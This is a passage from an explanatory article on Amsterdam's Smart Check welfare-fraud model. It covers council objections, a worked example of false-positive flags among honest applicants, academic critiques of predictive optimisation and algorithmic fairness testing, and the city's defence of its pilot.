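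Council members also thought the city was working on the wrong problem. One of them, Anke van der Vliet, has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s. She and other advocates wanted the city to address living costs that rise faster than benefits, the duty to document every change in a person's circumstances, and officials' distrust. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the elected city council, first heard of the project in the month the pilot was due to start. She recalled a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to contact people in person.

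The Participation Council no longer exists. The city withdrew the ordinance it was based on (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), following a proposal dated about two weeks after the alderman stopped Smart Check. The city thereby lost the only formal adviser that had opposed the project from the beginning, though the timing does not show that the two decisions were connected.

### How many honest people would a model flag?

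The council's point about proportion is partly arithmetical. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 3% of the applications are fraudulent, and a model flags 80% of the fraudulent applications and 10% of the honest ones. The two flagging rates are made up for this example and are not Smart Check's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Honest | 970 | 8,730 | 9,700 |
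| Total | 1,210 | 8,790 | 10,000 |

The model correctly clears 90% of honest applicants, but 970 of the 1,210 people it flags (80%) are honest. Honest applicants outnumber the others by 32 to 1, so wrongly flagging 10% of them produces more flags than detecting most of the others. If the model wrongly flagged only 5% of honest applicants, 485 of the 725 people flagged would still be honest. For half the flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag no more than about 2.5% of honest applicants.

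A defender of the model could point out from the same table that choosing 1,210 applications at random would catch only about 36 cases of fraud, while the model finds nearly seven times as many with the same number of investigations. Smart Check also looked for any significant error, not only fraud, and honest mistakes are more common than fraud, so a smaller share of its flags would have been pointless. And because an employee checked each flag first, some of those 970 people would never have met an investigator.

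Whether 970 wrong flags are too many therefore depends on what happens to the people flagged. The number may be acceptable if an official phones to ask for a missing document, but it is much harder to accept if officials read people's bank statements or visit their homes. The council and the city could have discussed this in 2021 using only the 3% figure and a range of plausible error rates. The discussion would also have given the data scientists a maximum error rate, above which the model would not have been worth building.

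### Are some goals unsuited to prediction?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a broader case against predictive optimisation, their term for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then use the prediction to make decisions about them. They collected 47 examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight of these examples in detail, including the care-management score that predicted cost.

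Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary American state that drops its minimum driving age and instead refuses a licence to anyone whose predicted risk of an accident is too high. Accidents fall at first. But the score depends heavily on wealth and neighbourhood, so families move to improve it. Parents cannot plan because nobody knows when a child will be allowed to drive. Teenagers who pass think they are safe drivers and take more risks, while those who fail cannot find out why. Most people would reject the scheme, and Wang and colleagues argue that similar systems in courts, schools and hiring seem more reasonable only because people have got used to them.

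They identify seven flaws, which they think better engineering cannot easily remove:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
2. The target variable differs from what people care about.
3. The training data do not match the people on whom an organisation uses the model.
4. Social outcomes are hard to predict.
5. Differences in performance between groups have no purely technical solution.
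6. Giving people a proper way to challenge decisions uses up much of the time the system was meant to save.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show why a system is not harmful, rather than critics having to prove that it is. They even call such systems illegitimate by default. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make the narrower claim that predictive optimisation fails by its own standards.

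Smart Check is not a clear example, because it did not forecast anyone's behaviour (any mistake was already in the application) and its labels were past human judgements. Wang and colleagues put systems that copy human judgement, such as automatic essay markers, in a separate category. They say these systems inherit every limitation of human judgement except inconsistency.

This weakens the fourth objection. De Zwart questioned whether a city may use past behaviour to judge future behaviour that it cannot predict, but an investigator can check whether an applicant has declared a savings account. The second, third and fifth objections apply fully, because the labels were investigators' opinions, the training cases were far more suspicious than ordinary applications, and the city had to choose between measures of fairness.

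The first objection applies in part, because the best response to a mistake in an application depends on the reason for it. Someone who misunderstood a question needs help with the form, whereas someone hiding income may need an investigation, and a single score for "investigation-worthiness" gives no way to tell them apart. Smart Check does partly fit a comparison that supporters of prediction often make, to deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast is enough for that decision because the umbrella has no effect on the rain, and investigating an application likewise does not change whether it contains a mistake.

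Narayanan, one of the same researchers, explains in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) why bias tests cannot settle such disputes. A famous investigation found that a tool for predicting reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Narayanan points out that even if it had found no difference, people could still object to jailing someone for a crime they have not committed. Similarly, if Smart Check had treated every group equally in the pilot, the council's objection about proportionality would have been just as strong. Because the city had made its decision depend mostly on a bias test, a better result might have led it to adopt the model without answering that objection.

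Narayanan also worries that organisations focus on audits and consultation during design and neglect later protections for individuals, such as explanations and appeals. Smart Check explained its scores better than most systems. However, the register describes three rounds of checking by staff and no way for an applicant to contest the flag itself.

### The city's defence

The city's supporters make two main arguments. The first is that stopping the model did not stop the discrimination. The city tested its caseworkers as well as the model, which few organisations do, and learned that the caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. It then went back to relying on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff.

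This is a strong argument against treating the old process as a safe default, and van der Vliet agrees that the process discriminates. But it gives weaker support to the model, which in the pilot showed bias in the same direction without finding errors more reliably. A city that knows its caseworkers are biased can retrain them, have a second person review each referral, or give them clearer rules, all without scoring every applicant. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but had postponed it several times by the time the reporters published their story in June 2025.

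The other argument is that the pilot served its purpose. De Koning said the city had set out to see whether the model worked, without assuming that it would. The city found out after testing it on about 1,600 applications and spending half a million euros, and a politician then stopped the project. Australian officials, by contrast, launched Robodebt nationally despite disappointing pilots.

The comparison is fair, and Amsterdam deserves credit for stopping. But the pilot was an expensive way to learn some of what it revealed, and it burdened real applicants because investigators acted on the model's flags. Before the pilot, the data showed the mismatch between the training cases and ordinary applications, and a test would have revealed the risk to parents. The earlier tests gave no sign that the bias would reverse, however, and only a trial on new applications could have exposed that.

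The city could not learn from a pilot whether it should be looking for suspicious applicants at all. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Dutch government already does something similar for smaller benefits. Another entry in the Algorithm Register describes a system that looks for people who may qualify for low-income support and, in uncertain cases, sends them a partly completed form to check and sign. If such a system were wrong about 970 people, they would receive a letter they did not need. It would still process personal data, though, so it would not satisfy everyone who objected to Smart Check.
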